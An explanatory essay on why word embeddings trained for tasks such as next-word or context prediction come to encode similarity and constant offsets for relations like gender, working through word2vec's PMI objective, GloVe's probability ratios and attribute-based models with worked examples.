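# Why relations such as gender, number and similarity appear in representations trained for other tasks

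## What is observed, and on which training tasks

Artificial neural networks compute with numbers, so a network that handles words or images must represent each one as a list of numbers, called a vector. A vector that stands for a word, an image or a stretch of text is called a representation, or an embedding. The network starts with random numbers, and training adjusts them until the network does its task well.

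Since the early 2010s, researchers have found that learned vectors often have structure that nobody built in. Words with related meanings lie close together. The step from the vector for "king" to the vector for "queen" is nearly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". Yet the networks were trained only on a simple task, such as predicting the next word of a sentence.

### Vectors, distances and offsets

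For single words the representation is simply a table. Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, gave each of the 100,000 words in their dictionary a column of 50 numbers, which makes five million numbers in all. When a word comes in, the network looks up its column and passes it to later layers, which turn the columns of several words into a prediction. The objective is the quantity that training minimises, usually some measure of how wrong the predictions are. Gradient descent is the procedure that minimises it. For each adjustable number θ in the network, those in the table included, the computer works out how the objective L would change if θ rose slightly, and then moves θ a small step in the direction that lowers L:

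θ ← θ − λ ∂L/∂θ

Here λ is the step size. Each step changes only the columns for the words in the current example, so a common word's vector is corrected far more often during training than a rare word's.

Real tables have fifty to several hundred numbers per word, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this invented example, the positions are man = (2, 1), woman = (2, 3), king = (5, 1) and queen = (5.5, 3).

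Distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is 2 between "man" and "woman" and 3 between "man" and "king". Cosine similarity ignores how long the vectors are and compares only their directions:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The product u · v multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and |u| is the length of u. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. By this measure "man" is closer to "king" (0.96) than to "woman" (0.87), but by straight-line distance it is closer to "woman". Which vectors count as close can therefore depend on the measure. The choice of measure is often a matter of convenience, and Collobert and colleagues call their own choice of straight-line distance arbitrary.

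An offset is the difference between two vectors. In the example, woman − man = (0, 2) and queen − king = (0.5, 2). These two offsets have a cosine similarity of 0.97, so they are almost parallel. Adding the first offset to "king" gives king − man + woman = (5, 3), which is half a unit from "queen" and at least two units from each of the other three words. The well-known equation "king − man + woman = queen" means only that the sum is near "queen", since it is hardly ever exactly equal.

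### Four training tasks

**Telling a real window of text from a damaged one.** Collobert and Weston used this task in 2008, and the 2011 paper gives it in detail. The network reads a window of 11 consecutive words from Wikipedia and outputs a score. It then scores the same window with the middle word swapped for another word from the dictionary. If f(x) is the score of the real window and f(x′) that of the damaged one, the objective for the pair is

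max(0, 1 − f(x) + f(x′))

The loss is zero when the real window scores at least 1 higher than the corrupted one. If the scores are 2.3 and 1.8, the loss is 0.5, and gradient descent raises the first score and lowers the second. The researchers preferred this comparison to estimating the probability of each word, partly because a probability has to be normalised over the whole dictionary, and partly because the most frequent phrases would then dominate the objective, even though rare but correct phrases are just as useful for learning syntax. Christopher Olah, a machine-learning researcher, explained a simpler version in his essay *Deep Learning, NLP, and Representations*, available in translation from Alibaba Cloud (2014). In his version, the network classifies five-word windows as valid or broken. For example, "cat sat on the mat" is valid and "cat sat song the mat" is broken.

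**Predicting neighbouring words.** Word2vec, a family of methods from Google, learns word vectors through this task. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) proposed two versions. One predicts a word from the words around it, and the other predicts the surrounding words from the one in the middle. In both, a window slides along the text so that each word is at the centre in turn (KDnuggets, *The Amazing Power of Word Vectors*, 2016). The designers removed the non-linear hidden layer that made earlier networks slow because they expected a simpler model trained on far more text to do better, and they got good vectors in less than a day of computing. In the version most people came to use, every word has two vectors, u for its role at the centre and v for its role as a neighbour. Training raises the product u · v for pairs of words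 that occur together and lowers it for pairs drawn at random. Afterwards, users normally keep only the centre vectors.

In **next-word prediction**, the network receives only the preceding words. *Distributed Representations*, a set of lecture slides by Grosse and Ba, starts from the simplest such model, a table of probabilities. After "New York" the next word is "city" with probability 0.48, and after "the fat" it is "cat" with probability 0.21. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, so it is 0.73 if "city" follows "New York" and 1.56 if "cat" follows "the fat". A table becomes impractical as contexts get longer. With 100,000 words there are 10^15 possible three-word contexts, and almost none of them occur in any corpus. A network that first turns words into vectors can do better, because a new sentence may consist of words whose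 vectors resemble those of a sentence it was trained on. Large language models today start with the same task, but they predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

**Naming the class of an image.** The network receives the pixels and must choose a label from a fixed list. Olah's *Visualizing Representations* (2015) uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which each image is a vector of 784 numbers. The representation is the output of a middle layer (100 numbers in Olah's example), which the network computes for each image rather than storing as a row or column in a table. The training target is a one-hot label, which consists of ten numbers, with a 1 in the place of the correct digit and a 0 everywhere else. The label for "3" is therefore as far from the label for "8" as from the label for "1", regardless of how similar the digits look.

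### What turned up

The clearest early evidence on similarity comes from a comparison in the 2011 paper. The researchers first trained a network on semantic role labelling, which means marking who did what to whom. In "John ate the apple", John is the eater and the apple is the thing eaten. They then looked up which words were nearest to a few query words, and did the same for a network trained only on real and damaged windows. These are the four nearest neighbours of five of the queries.

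| Query word | After role labelling alone | After real and damaged windows |
|---|---|---|
| France | persuade, Faw, Blackstock, Giorgi | Austria, Belgium, Germany, Italy |
| Xbox | decadent, Divo, Verus, oxide | Amiga, PlayStation, MSX, iPod |
| reddish | widescreen, Antica, shabby, awe | greenish, bluish, pinkish, purplish |
| scratched | odd, Anchieta, emigration, marking | nailed, smashed, punched, popped |
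| megabits | PPA, Uddin, biologically, kayak | octets, Mb/s, bit/s, baud |

The left-hand lists are noise, but the right-hand lists group words by both meaning and grammar. For example, the neighbours of "scratched" are all past forms of verbs for rough things done to an object. The vectors group words that people use in similar contexts, which is a looser relation than having the same meaning. The ten nearest neighbours of "Jesus" include "Satan" as well as "God" and "Christ", and those of "megabits" include "carats", presumably because both are units.

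The table does not isolate the effect of the training task, because the two networks also differed in the amount of text they were trained on, about 950,000 words of labelled newspaper text for the first and 631 million words of Wikipedia for the second. Collobert and colleagues attribute the first result to the shortage of text. Many dictionary words appeared only a few times in the labelled data, too few for training to adjust their 50 numbers usefully. The table does show that not every language task automatically produces vectors like these.

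Olah's 2015 essay shows the same grouping on a larger scale. He projected a whole vocabulary into two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep near neighbours close together, and found regions for cities, food, body parts, feelings, relatives and verbs of travel. Only nearness is meaningful on such a map; the axes are not. His digit network is a weaker example. The ten digits are tangled together in the raw pixels and much better separated in the middle layer, but the network was trained to separate them. Relations between the classes, such as a 3 lying nearer to an 8 than to a 1, would be structure it was not trained to produce, and separation alone is no evidence of them.

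Offsets were more surprising. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) examined the input table of a recurrent network, which reads text word by word, after it had been trained as a language model. They found that each relation had a characteristic offset. The step from "apple" to "apples" is close to the step from "car" to "cars", and the step from "man" to "woman" is close to that from "king" to "queen". Researchers have since reported the pattern for the past tense ("capture" and "captured"), for countries and their languages ("France" and "French") and for countries and their capitals. The New Savanna blog post *Vector semantics, you know* (2018) gives an example with capitals, in which Paris − France + Poland lands at Warsaw.

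To measure this, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig used questions of the form "a is to a* as b is to what?", without naming the relation. The computer forms the vector b − a + a* and finds the word closest to it. For the royal example, as Church describes it in a 2016 article on word2vec, the computer compares every word in the vocabulary with king + woman − man and keeps the best match. The score is the share of questions for which the best match is the expected word. Guessing at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 words would give a score of about one in 100,000, so even a modest score means that the offsets carry information about the relation. How much they carry is less clear, because the scoring method turned out to have faults.

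The network in the 2013 quiz was trained to predict the next word, so in that respect it was closer to a present-day language model than word2vec is. Popular accounts usually credit the discovery to word2vec, which makes the effect look peculiar to a method designed only to produce word vectors. A modern model still has an input table, but the interesting vectors are now the ones it computes for every word at every layer, which depend on the rest of the text. Whether offsets survive in those vectors has to be tested separately, and Bau Lab's *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* examines the question in Llama-2-7b, a language model that Meta released in 2023.

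### In what sense the objective is "unrelated"

Olah's 2014 essay treats all these properties as side effects. *【阅读笔记】Deep Learning, NLP, and Representations*, ZH奶酪's Chinese reading notes on the essay, paraphrases him as calling them by-products, including both the closeness of similar words and the matching vector differences between man and woman, uncle and aunt, and king and queen. On this view, the network was trained only to do a simple task, and the geometry emerged as it learned to do it.

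The term "side effect" is right about the objective but somewhat misleading about the researchers. Collobert and colleagues wanted similar words to end up close together because a network's output changes smoothly with its input, so similar vectors would lead to similar answers for similar sentences. Olah himself wrote in 2015 that such tasks are contrived, and that people set them in order to get good representations. The term fits the offsets better than it fits closeness, since Mikolov, Yih and Zweig describe themselves as surprised by how well the vectors captured regularities of this kind.

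In every case, the training objective is "unrelated" in the sense that its formula does not specify the relation. The window objective above has terms for the scores of a real window and a damaged one, but no term for gender, number or capital cities, and no list of word pairs that should stand in the same relation. The training data may still contain plenty of evidence of these relations. English sentences about queens and women contain "she" and "her" far more often than sentences about kings and men do, and a network that has to score how well a word fits a gap can exploit the difference.

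If someone shuffled all the words of Wikipedia into random order and trained on the window task exactly as before, the real middle word would fit its neighbours no better than any other word of equal frequency. The vectors could then reflect only how common each word is, and similarity of meaning would no longer bring "France" close to "Austria". So the relations have to come from the text. The objective pushes the vectors to capture whatever in the text helps with the prediction, but not every task has this effect. *On word embeddings* reports that most networks produce vectors that suit their own task and are of little use elsewhere, while language modelling, which depends on the meanings of words, produces vectors much like those of word2vec.

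These observations leave three questions open. The first is how the statistics of the data, the limited number of dimensions and gradient descent produce the geometry. A network would plausibly pick up on "she" and "her", but it is much less clear why the result should be the same offset for royalty, relatives and professions. The second is why vectors trained on one task help with another, as the window-trained vectors did when Collobert and colleagues used them in their labelling networks. The third is what finding a gender direction inside a trained model proves about how the model works.

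## How predicting context gives similar words similar vectors

Similarity is the easiest of these relations to explain. Words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts, and training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Linguists made the first claim long before anyone trained word vectors, and it has well-known exceptions. The second can be shown with arithmetic, which for word2vec is short enough to do by hand.

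### The distributional hypothesis

Linguists call the first claim the distributional hypothesis, and usually trace it to Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth. In *Distributional Structure*, Harris (1954) asked whether language has a distributional structure, and defined a word's distribution as the sum of all the environments in which it occurs. Firth expressed the idea in a 1957 essay, writing that you know a word by the company it keeps.

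Readers can often infer roughly what an unfamiliar word means from its context. The sentence "She poured herself a cup of hot yaupon and added some honey" suggests that yaupon is a drink. A few more sentences about its leaves and caffeine would suggest that it is similar to tea, even if none of them defined it. One sentence is weak evidence, since "soup" also fits after "a cup of hot". The hypothesis concerns the whole pattern of a word's contexts across a large body of text.

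### Same contexts, same corrections

For every real pair of a word and a neighbour, called the context, word2vec adds k fake pairs with the same word and a random context, and the model has to tell which pairs are real. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) introduced this method, negative sampling, in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* to save computing time. Predicting the neighbour directly would require scoring every word in the vocabulary at every step, and vocabularies run from 100,000 to 10 million words. Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 fake pairs per real pair worked well on small datasets, and that 2 to 5 could be enough on large ones.

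Let u be the vector of the word, v_c the vector of its real context, and v_1 to v_k the vectors of the random contexts. The loss for one real pair and its fakes is

−log σ(u · v_c) − [log σ(−u · v_1) + … + log σ(−u · v_k)]

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the model uses σ(u · v) as the probability that a pair is real. All logarithms here are natural.

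Without the fake pairs, training could make all the vectors identical and simply lengthen them, as Goldberg and Levy (2014) point out in *word2vec Explained*. Once every dot product reached about 40, the model would give each real pair a probability of practically 1, but the vectors would carry no information. Goldberg and Levy also suggest why each word needs one vector as a word and another as a context. "Dog" seldom occurs next to "dog", so that pair should get a low score, but the dot product of a vector with itself can never be negative.

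In one step of gradient descent, the real pair moves u towards v_c, by an amount proportional to 1 − σ(u · v_c). A pair that the model already rates as real therefore moves it very little. Each fake pair moves u away from the random context's vector, in proportion to σ(u · v). On average over the text, the push on u per real pair is

Σ_c [P(c|w) σ(−u · v_c) − k P(c) σ(u · v_c)] v_c

P(c|w) is the share of word w's neighbours that are c, and P(c) is the share of all neighbours in the text that are c. The formula depends on w only through the word's current position u and P(c|w), which is roughly its distribution in Harris's sense. It does not use the word's spelling or meaning.

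Suppose that "sofa" and "couch" had exactly the same neighbours in the same proportions. Their vectors start at different random positions, so their updates differ at first. But Goldberg and Levy note that if the context vectors stay fixed, learning the word vectors is ordinary logistic regression, which is a convex problem. The loss for each word then normally has a single minimum. Both words have the same loss function, so gradient descent takes their vectors to the same place. In real training the context vectors also move, and the whole problem is no longer convex. At each moment, though, the two words still share one convex loss function, and small, equally frequent steps down it do not, on average, move their vectors further apart.

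No two real words have identical distributions. If words a and b stand at the same position, the difference between their average pushes is

Σ_c [P(c|a) − P(c|b)] σ(−u · v_c) v_c

The part due to the fake pairs cancels, so the remaining difference between the two words comes only from contexts that one has more often than the other. Words with nearly the same contexts therefore end up with similar vectors, and any gap between those vectors reflects the contexts in which the words differ.

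### Sentences the model has never met

This closeness helps a language model with new sentences. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) proposed learning the vectors together with the next-word predictions, so that each training sentence would also inform the model about a huge number of similar sentences.

Bengio and colleagues give the example "The cat is walking in the bedroom". Adding this sentence to a table of word sequences does almost nothing to help predict "A dog was running in a room", because the two share only the word "in". When gradient descent raises a network's probability for "bedroom" after the first six words, it changes weights that also process the vectors for "a dog was running in a". If those vectors are close to the vectors for "the cat is walking in the", the output changes in nearly the same way, and since "room" resembles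 "bedroom", its probability rises too. Six of the seven words in the first sentence have a near-equivalent in the second, so one training sentence raises the probability of 64 combinations. Bengio and colleagues used vocabularies of around 17,000 words and represented each word with only 30 to 100 numbers.

Similar vectors also improve prediction during training, because they let a network with few numbers per word reuse what it has learned about "cat" when it processes "dog".

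### The value that training aims for

In *word2vec Explained*, Goldberg and Levy gave the intuition that words with many shared contexts would get similar vectors, but called it "very hand-wavy". They answered the question of why the method works with "Good question. We don't really know." Later in 2014, they gave a more exact account in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, where they worked out which value the product u · v would take for each pair if training could choose every product separately.

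The answer uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure that linguists already used for how strongly two words go together. It is the logarithm of how much more often the two co-occur than they would by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))] = log [n(w, c) N / (n(w) n(c))]

N is the number of real pairs in the training data, n(w) the number that contain the word, n(c) the number that contain the context, and n(w, c) the number that contain both.

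To find the best product for one pair, collect every term of the loss in which that pair occurs. It turns up n(w, c) times as a real pair. The software also draws k n(w) random contexts for the word, and a fraction n(c)/N of them will be c, so the pair turns up about k n(w) n(c)/N times as a fake. Writing x for u · v, the loss for the pair is

L(x) = −n(w, c) log σ(x) − [k n(w) n(c)/N] log σ(−x)

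The derivative of log σ(x) is σ(−x), so

dL/dx = −n(w, c) σ(−x) + [k n(w) n(c)/N] σ(x)

At the minimum the derivative is zero. Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = e^x, this gives

e^x = n(w, c) N / [k n(w) n(c)]

and, after taking logarithms,

u · v = PMI(w, c) − log k

Suppose a text has 1,000,000 word-context pairs. A word occurs in 1,000 of them, a context in 2,000, and the two together in 20. By chance, they would occur together in 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 pairs. They occur together ten times as often as that, so the PMI is ln 10 = 2.30. With k = 5, the best product is 2.30 − ln 5 = 2.30 − 1.61 = 0.69.

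The yes-or-no task gives the same number. This pair appears 20 times as real and about 5 × 2 = 10 times as fake, so the best probability the model can give to "real" is 20/30, or two thirds. A product of 0.69 gives that probability, since σ(0.69) is two thirds. If the two words had appeared together only twice, as chance predicts, the PMI would be 0 and the best product −1.61. If they had never appeared together, the PMI would be minus infinity, and training would keep lowering the product for as long as it ran.

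The PMI values form a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, so each row describes the contexts in which a word appears. A word's overall frequency doesn't affect its row. If "sofa" is twice as common as "couch" but has the same contexts in the same proportions, then n(w) and n(w, c) both double and the row stays the same. Two words with identical rows must have the same product with every context vector, and if the context vectors point in enough different directions, the two word vectors must be identical. However, Levy and Goldberg said they knew of no formal proof that the method makes the product between two similar words as large as possible.

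A similar explanation applies to next-word prediction, but with a different table. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) studies a simplified language model in which training chooses each context's vector freely, instead of computing it from the words. Each entry in the table is 1 if a word ever follows a given context in the training data and 0 if it never does, minus the average for that context. In the paper's toy data, made of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is" followed by a plant, the words for plants follow many of the same contexts and so have similar rows. After training, plant words lie on one side of the space and animal words on the other. The model leaves out the network that normally computes the context vectors, which is a large simplification, so the result makes it plausible that large language models work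 this way but does not establish it.

### Too few dimensions for the table

The derivation assumed that each product can take its best value independently of the others. In general, that takes about as many dimensions as there are words or contexts. *InfiniteWalk* (2020), a paper on vectors for the nodes of networks, lists this among the assumptions of the proof and notes that later work relaxes the conditions. In practice, word vectors have far fewer dimensions. Levy and Goldberg's experiments on Wikipedia had a vocabulary of 189,533 words, which gives a table of 36 billion cells. With 500 numbers per vector, the word and context vectors together hold 190 million numbers, about one for every 190 cells.

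So training has to compress the table. With d dimensions, the products are a sum of d simple patterns, each pairing a profile over words with a profile over contexts. An independent pattern of this kind is called a mode of the table, and its strength measures how much of the table it accounts for. Suppose 50 words for drinks each have a PMI of 1 with 40 contexts such as "cup", "pour" and "sip", and 0 elsewhere. One dimension can reproduce the whole block, which removes 50 × 40 × 1² = 2,000 units of squared error. If one odd newspaper story also gives "tea" a PMI of 5 with "submarine", using a dimension for that one cell would remove only 25 units. When the number of dimensions is limited, training therefore keeps the block and leaves out the link between "tea" and "submarine".

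Compression also affects word pairs that never occur together in the training text. If "yaupon" never occurs near "sip" but does occur near "cup" and "pour", its vector becomes similar to those of other drinks, so its product with "sip" is still fairly high.

It is unclear how much of the similarity depends on this compression. Levy and Goldberg compared word2vec with an uncompressed table of positive PMI, in which every negative value becomes 0. They ranked the word pairs in WordSim353, a standard test set, by similarity and measured the correlation with people's ratings. In its best setting the uncompressed table reached a correlation of 0.687, a compressed version 0.691 and word2vec, with 1,000 dimensions, 0.666. Most of the information about similarity is therefore already in the counts, and extracting it does not require a neural network. Levy and Goldberg suggest that dropping the negative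 values does little harm because people easily think of "snow" as going with "Canada" but hardly ever think of "desert" as not going with it. Grammar is an exception, because verbs are alike in rarely coming straight after "the".

But the quality of the vectors depends heavily on how the table is compressed. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) trained vectors of 200 numbers for 10,000 words on two billion tokens of Wikipedia. Word2vec scored 0.698 on WordSim353, while ordinary least-squares compression of the PMI table scored 0.221. Pairs that almost never occur together have very large negative PMI values, and the least-squares fit mostly reproduces those. Word2vec gives more weight to pairs that appear more often, whether as real or fake pairs. Using positive PMI, which has no negative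 values, raised the least-squares score to 0.690. Much earlier, Bengio and colleagues had tried compressing raw co-occurrence frequencies into fixed word vectors for their language model, without success.

Word2vec factorises the PMI table only at an ideal solution, which training does not reach. Levy and Goldberg found that, with one fake pair per real pair, the objective was 31% away from its best value at 100 dimensions and still 7% away at 1,000. Karkada and colleagues report that the loss is so flat around the ideal solution that gradient descent remains far from it after any realistic training time. They solve a close approximation of word2vec exactly for limited dimensions.

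### Frequency, window size and opposites

In the ideal solution a word's frequency doesn't affect its vector, but in real training it does. A rare word's vector gets few updates, so it may still be changing long after the vector of a common synonym has settled. The distance between them then partly reflects how common each word is. The counts for rare words are also unreliable. In the text with 1,000,000 pairs, a word that occurs 10 times and a context that occurs 100 times would be expected to occur together 0.001 times by chance. A single accidental co-occurrence therefore gives a PMI of ln 1,000 = 6.9, three times the value for the pair that occurred together 20 times.

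Mikolov and colleagues adjusted word2vec for frequency in two ways. One was to draw the fake contexts in proportion to frequency raised to the power ¾, which they found clearly better than plain frequency on every task they tried. A context 100 times rarer than another then comes up as a fake only about 32 times less often, and the extra fakes lower its dot products with the word vectors. *IMAGINATOR* (2023), a paper on joint vectors for images and words, describes this smoothing as a cure for PMI's bias towards rare words, though smoothing can only reduce the noise in small counts.

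The other adjustment was to delete many occurrences of very common words before training. If a word makes up a fraction f of the text, the software deletes each occurrence with probability 1 − √(t/f), where t is usually about 0.00001. A word that makes up 1% of the text loses 97% of its occurrences. These deletions remove little information, because almost every word occurs near "the", and they made training 2 to 10 times faster.

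Deleting words also changes which kind of similarity the vectors capture. The software deletes them before it forms the pairs, so a five-word window reaches further into the sentence. Goldberg and Levy suggest that this brings in more distant content words, making the similarities more topical. In "The orchestra will play Mozart in Vienna on Friday", the words next to "Vienna" are "in" and "on", which would suit any city. A wider window takes in "Mozart" and "orchestra". Narrow windows therefore tend to put "Vienna" near "Boston" and "London", which have the same function in a sentence, and wide ones move it towards "waltz" and "Austrian". There is no single right answer to whether "Vienna" is more similar to "Boston" or to "waltz", so whoever sets the window size chooses between these kinds of similarity, often without meaning to.

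Opposites are a more serious problem. Water, weather and coffee can all be hot or cold, and "too", "very" and "getting" come before both words. The distributions of "hot" and "cold" are nearly the same, so by the arithmetic above their vectors must end up close together. "Satan" appeared among the nearest neighbours of "Jesus" in the table from 2011 for much the same reason. In effect, closeness measures how easily one word can replace another in a text, and "cold" can replace "hot" in most sentences, even though the swap reverses the meaning.

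Training on more text does not push opposites such as "hot" and "cold" far apart, because people use them in many of the same contexts, and a larger sample only gives a more precise measure of that overlap. This is a problem for tasks that depend on the difference between opposites. For example, a program that judges film reviews by word similarity alone may treat "good" and "bad" as near-synonyms. To push such words far apart, the training needs something else, such as a list of opposites or labels that depend on the difference. There is still a small gap between the vectors for "hot" and "cold", because "ice" and "shiver" occur more often with "cold", and "oven" and "steam" with "hot". Many of the same contexts separate "freezing" from "boiling".

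## Why a relation such as gender becomes a constant direction

The words "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" lie in the same part of the space because they appear in similar contexts. That alone doesn't make them form a parallelogram, in which the offset from "king" to "queen" matches the offset from "man" to "woman". An offset reflects the contexts in which two words differ. For the two offsets to match, "king" has to differ from "queen" in the same contexts, and to the same degree, as "man" differs from "woman".

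Older explanations either take this regularity for granted or rest on assumptions that real text and vectors violate. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives it from a simpler idea. The paper treats each word as a list of attributes, which are properties, such as feminine or plural, that many words share. Each attribute affects in its own way which words appear nearby.

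### Constant ratios

In 2014 Pennington, Socher and Manning built GloVe, a rival to word2vec, around a comparison of probabilities. Suppose that "her" makes up 0.2% of the neighbours of "king" and 1.6% of those of "queen", and 0.3% of the neighbours of "man" and 2.4% of those of "woman". These figures are invented, but they show the pattern: within each pair the ratio is 1 to 8. "Throne" is far more common near "king" and "queen" than near the other two, yet within each pair its ratio is close to 1. Pennington and his co-authors conjectured that an analogy holds when the ratios match for every context word c:

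P(c|king) / P(c|queen) ≈ P(c|man) / P(c|woman)

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved this for an ideal word2vec whose vectors reproduce the whole PMI table. There, as shown above, u · v_c = log [P(c|w) / P(c)] − log k. Subtracting the equation for "queen" from the one for "king" removes both P(c) and log k:

(u_king − u_queen) · v_c = log [P(c|king) / P(c|queen)]

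If "man" and "woman" have the same ratio as "king" and "queen" for every context c, then the vector u_king − u_queen − u_man + u_woman has a dot product of zero with every context vector. If the context vectors span the space, only the zero vector has that property, so the offsets u_king − u_queen and u_man − u_woman are equal. Conversely, equal offsets imply equal ratios.

Constant ratios in text are therefore equivalent to constant offsets between vectors. The proof doesn't explain why English has constant ratios. It also requires the vectors to fit the PMI table perfectly, which vectors of a few hundred numbers can't do.

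Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the imperfect fit matters little, since the sum only has to be near the right word. Word2vec also fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones, and the familiar analogies mostly involve frequent pairs. On Wikipedia, common countries and their capitals occur together a median of about 3,400 times, and vector arithmetic answers 95.4% of the questions about them correctly. For countries and their currencies, the median is 19 times and accuracy is 9.2%.

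According to a second theorem by Ethayarajh and colleagues, PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y), which depends on how often the two words of a pair occur together, must be the same for every pair in a relation. The evidence fits moderately well, since accuracy across 14 relations was lower where this quantity varied more (correlation −0.70). But the theorem requires that every word occur near itself at the same rate, that the context vectors be a scaled copy of the word vectors, and that the four words of each analogy lie in a plane. These conditions are still not quite enough, because four points in a plane with equal opposite sides can form a crossed bow tie instead of a parallelogram. The proof about ratios doesn't require any of these conditions and is more useful.

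### A random walk through a uniform space

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) addressed the imperfect fit in *RAND-WALK*. They model a writer's topic as a vector t that changes slowly through the text. At each step, the probability of writing word w is proportional to exp(t · u_w), where u_w is the word's vector, so words whose vectors point towards the current topic come up more often. Two words then occur near each other if they are likely under the same topics.

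To get from this story to PMI, Arora and colleagues assume that the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions. The total that makes the probabilities add up to 1, called Z, is then almost the same for every topic. Averaging over all topics gives, for vectors of d numbers,

log P(w) ≈ |u_w|² / 2d − log Z

log P(w, w′) ≈ |u_w + u_w′|² / 2d − 2 log Z

Subtracting log P(w) and log P(w′) from the second line gives PMI(w, w′) ≈ u_w · u_w′ / d. Levy and Goldberg had derived a similar formula only for vectors with no limit on the number of dimensions. This one holds only approximately, but it also applies to vectors with few dimensions. When Arora and colleagues fitted vectors to PMI, the average error was 17%. An analogy involves six such products, and the best answer usually beats the second best by a small margin, so errors of that size ought to produce wrong answers.

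Each context word gives one noisy equation for the offset between "king" and "queen". There are far more equations than unknowns, so most of the noise averages out. The paper's Wikipedia vocabulary gives 68,430 equations, for example, and if each vector has 300 numbers, there are only 300 unknowns. Under the paper's assumptions, the relative error shrinks by a factor of √(d/n), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of words. In this example the factor is about 0.07. Low dimensionality therefore helps with analogies as well as saving memory.

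The evidence for an even spread is mixed. For 1,000 random topics, the total Z stayed mostly within 10% of its average, as predicted. The squared length of a word's vector also rose with the logarithm of its frequency, with a correlation of 0.75. But Korchinski and colleagues note that a perfectly even spread would make all the modes of the PMI table equally strong, and on Wikipedia their strengths vary widely. A space with no preferred directions also does not explain why gender would have its own direction. Arora and colleagues assume constant ratios, plus noise, for each relation they want to explain. They show how a constant offset can survive compression, but not why the text has that regularity.

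### Paraphrases

Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, tried to do without assumptions about the arrangement of the vectors. By their definition, "king" paraphrases the set {man, royal} if the words found around "king" have the same distribution as the words found where "man" and "royal" occur together. Suppose that "man" and "royal" occur independently of each other, both in the text as a whole and in the neighbourhood of any given context word c. Then

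log [P(c|man, royal) / P(c)] = PMI(man, c) + PMI(royal, c)

and if "king" is a good paraphrase, the left-hand side is close to PMI(king, c). The PMI rows for "man" and "royal" then add up to the row for "king", and so do the vectors, provided that compression roughly preserves sums. When the conditions fail, the equation has explicit error terms. One measures how bad the paraphrase is, and the others measure how far the words in the set depend on each other.

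Allen and Hospedales interpret the full analogy, "man is to king as woman is to queen", as the claim that {king, woman} paraphrases {man, queen}. This means that passages where "king" and "woman" occur together should have much the same vocabulary as passages where "man" and "queen" do.

*Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) tested the paraphrase account on 100 million characters of Wikipedia, using a standard set of analogies called BATS. Only 16% of the word pairs that the account relies on occurred together within a window of five words, so its error terms were undefined for most analogies. Word2vec, trained on the same text with the same window, still solved the analogies about as well as expected.

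For the pairs that did occur, Fournier and Dunbar ranked all of the about 100 million paraphrases that they could form from the 10,000 most frequent words. The pair that completes the analogy had an average rank in the millions for nearly every type of relation. It should rank near the top if analogies worked because of good paraphrases.

The test has weaknesses. The corpus is small, counts of three words together are even sparser than counts of two, and the researchers had to replace many undefined logarithms with a fixed large number. A bigger corpus would surely make some of the paraphrases look better. But word2vec learned the relations from the same small corpus. The equation that Allen and Hospedales derived is still mathematically correct, but it doesn't explain where the regularity comes from, because the passages it depends on are mostly missing from the text.

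### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues model a word's meaning as a list of features, as psychologists have long done. Each word has d attributes, and each attribute is either +1 or −1. "King" might be royal (+1) and masculine (+1), and "queen" royal (+1) and feminine (−1). At first the model includes every possible combination of attributes, which gives 2^d words.

The main assumption is that attributes act independently. Each one multiplies the chance that two words occur together by its own factor, which depends only on the values that the two words have for that attribute:

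P(i, j) / [P(i) P(j)] = F_1(a_1, b_1) × F_2(a_2, b_2) × … × F_d(a_d, b_d)

Here a_1 to a_d are the attributes of word i, and b_1 to b_d are those of word j. In the simplest case, where half of all words have each value, F_k is 1 + s_k if the two words agree on attribute k and 1 − s_k if they differ. The strength s_k ranges from 0, where the attribute has no effect on a word's neighbours, to 1, where words with opposite values never occur together. If one value is rarer, the factors change so that the probabilities still add up to 1. With q = p/(1 − p), where p is the share of words with the rarer value, the factor is 1 + s_k when both words have the rarer value, 1 − q s_k when they differ, and 1 + q² s_k when both have the more common value.

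The constant ratios of GloVe follow from this. "King" and "queen" differ only in gender, so the factors for royalty and everything else cancel in the ratio P(c|king)/P(c|queen), leaving a number that depends only on the gender of c. The ratio P(c|man)/P(c|woman) reduces to the same number for the same reason.

The constant offset follows when the objective uses logarithms. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

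PMI(i, j) = log F_1(a_1, b_1) + log F_2(a_2, b_2) + … + log F_d(a_d, b_d)

Each term is a small table with three different entries (both +1, both −1, or one of each), so three coefficients are enough to reproduce it:

log F_k(a, b) = δ_k + η_k (a + b) + γ_k a b

Nowhere in the sum does one attribute of a word multiply another attribute of the same word. The rows of the PMI table are therefore built from just d + 1 patterns, one that is constant and one for each attribute. When the vectors reproduce this table, the vector of every word takes the form

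u = g_0 + a_1 g_1 + a_2 g_2 + … + a_d g_d

with the same vectors g_0 to g_d for all words. Mathematicians call such a formula affine in the attributes. Changing one attribute from −1 to +1 adds 2g_k to the vector, whatever the word's other attributes are. That makes g_k a concept direction, meaning a direction in the space along which one attribute varies, independently of the rest.

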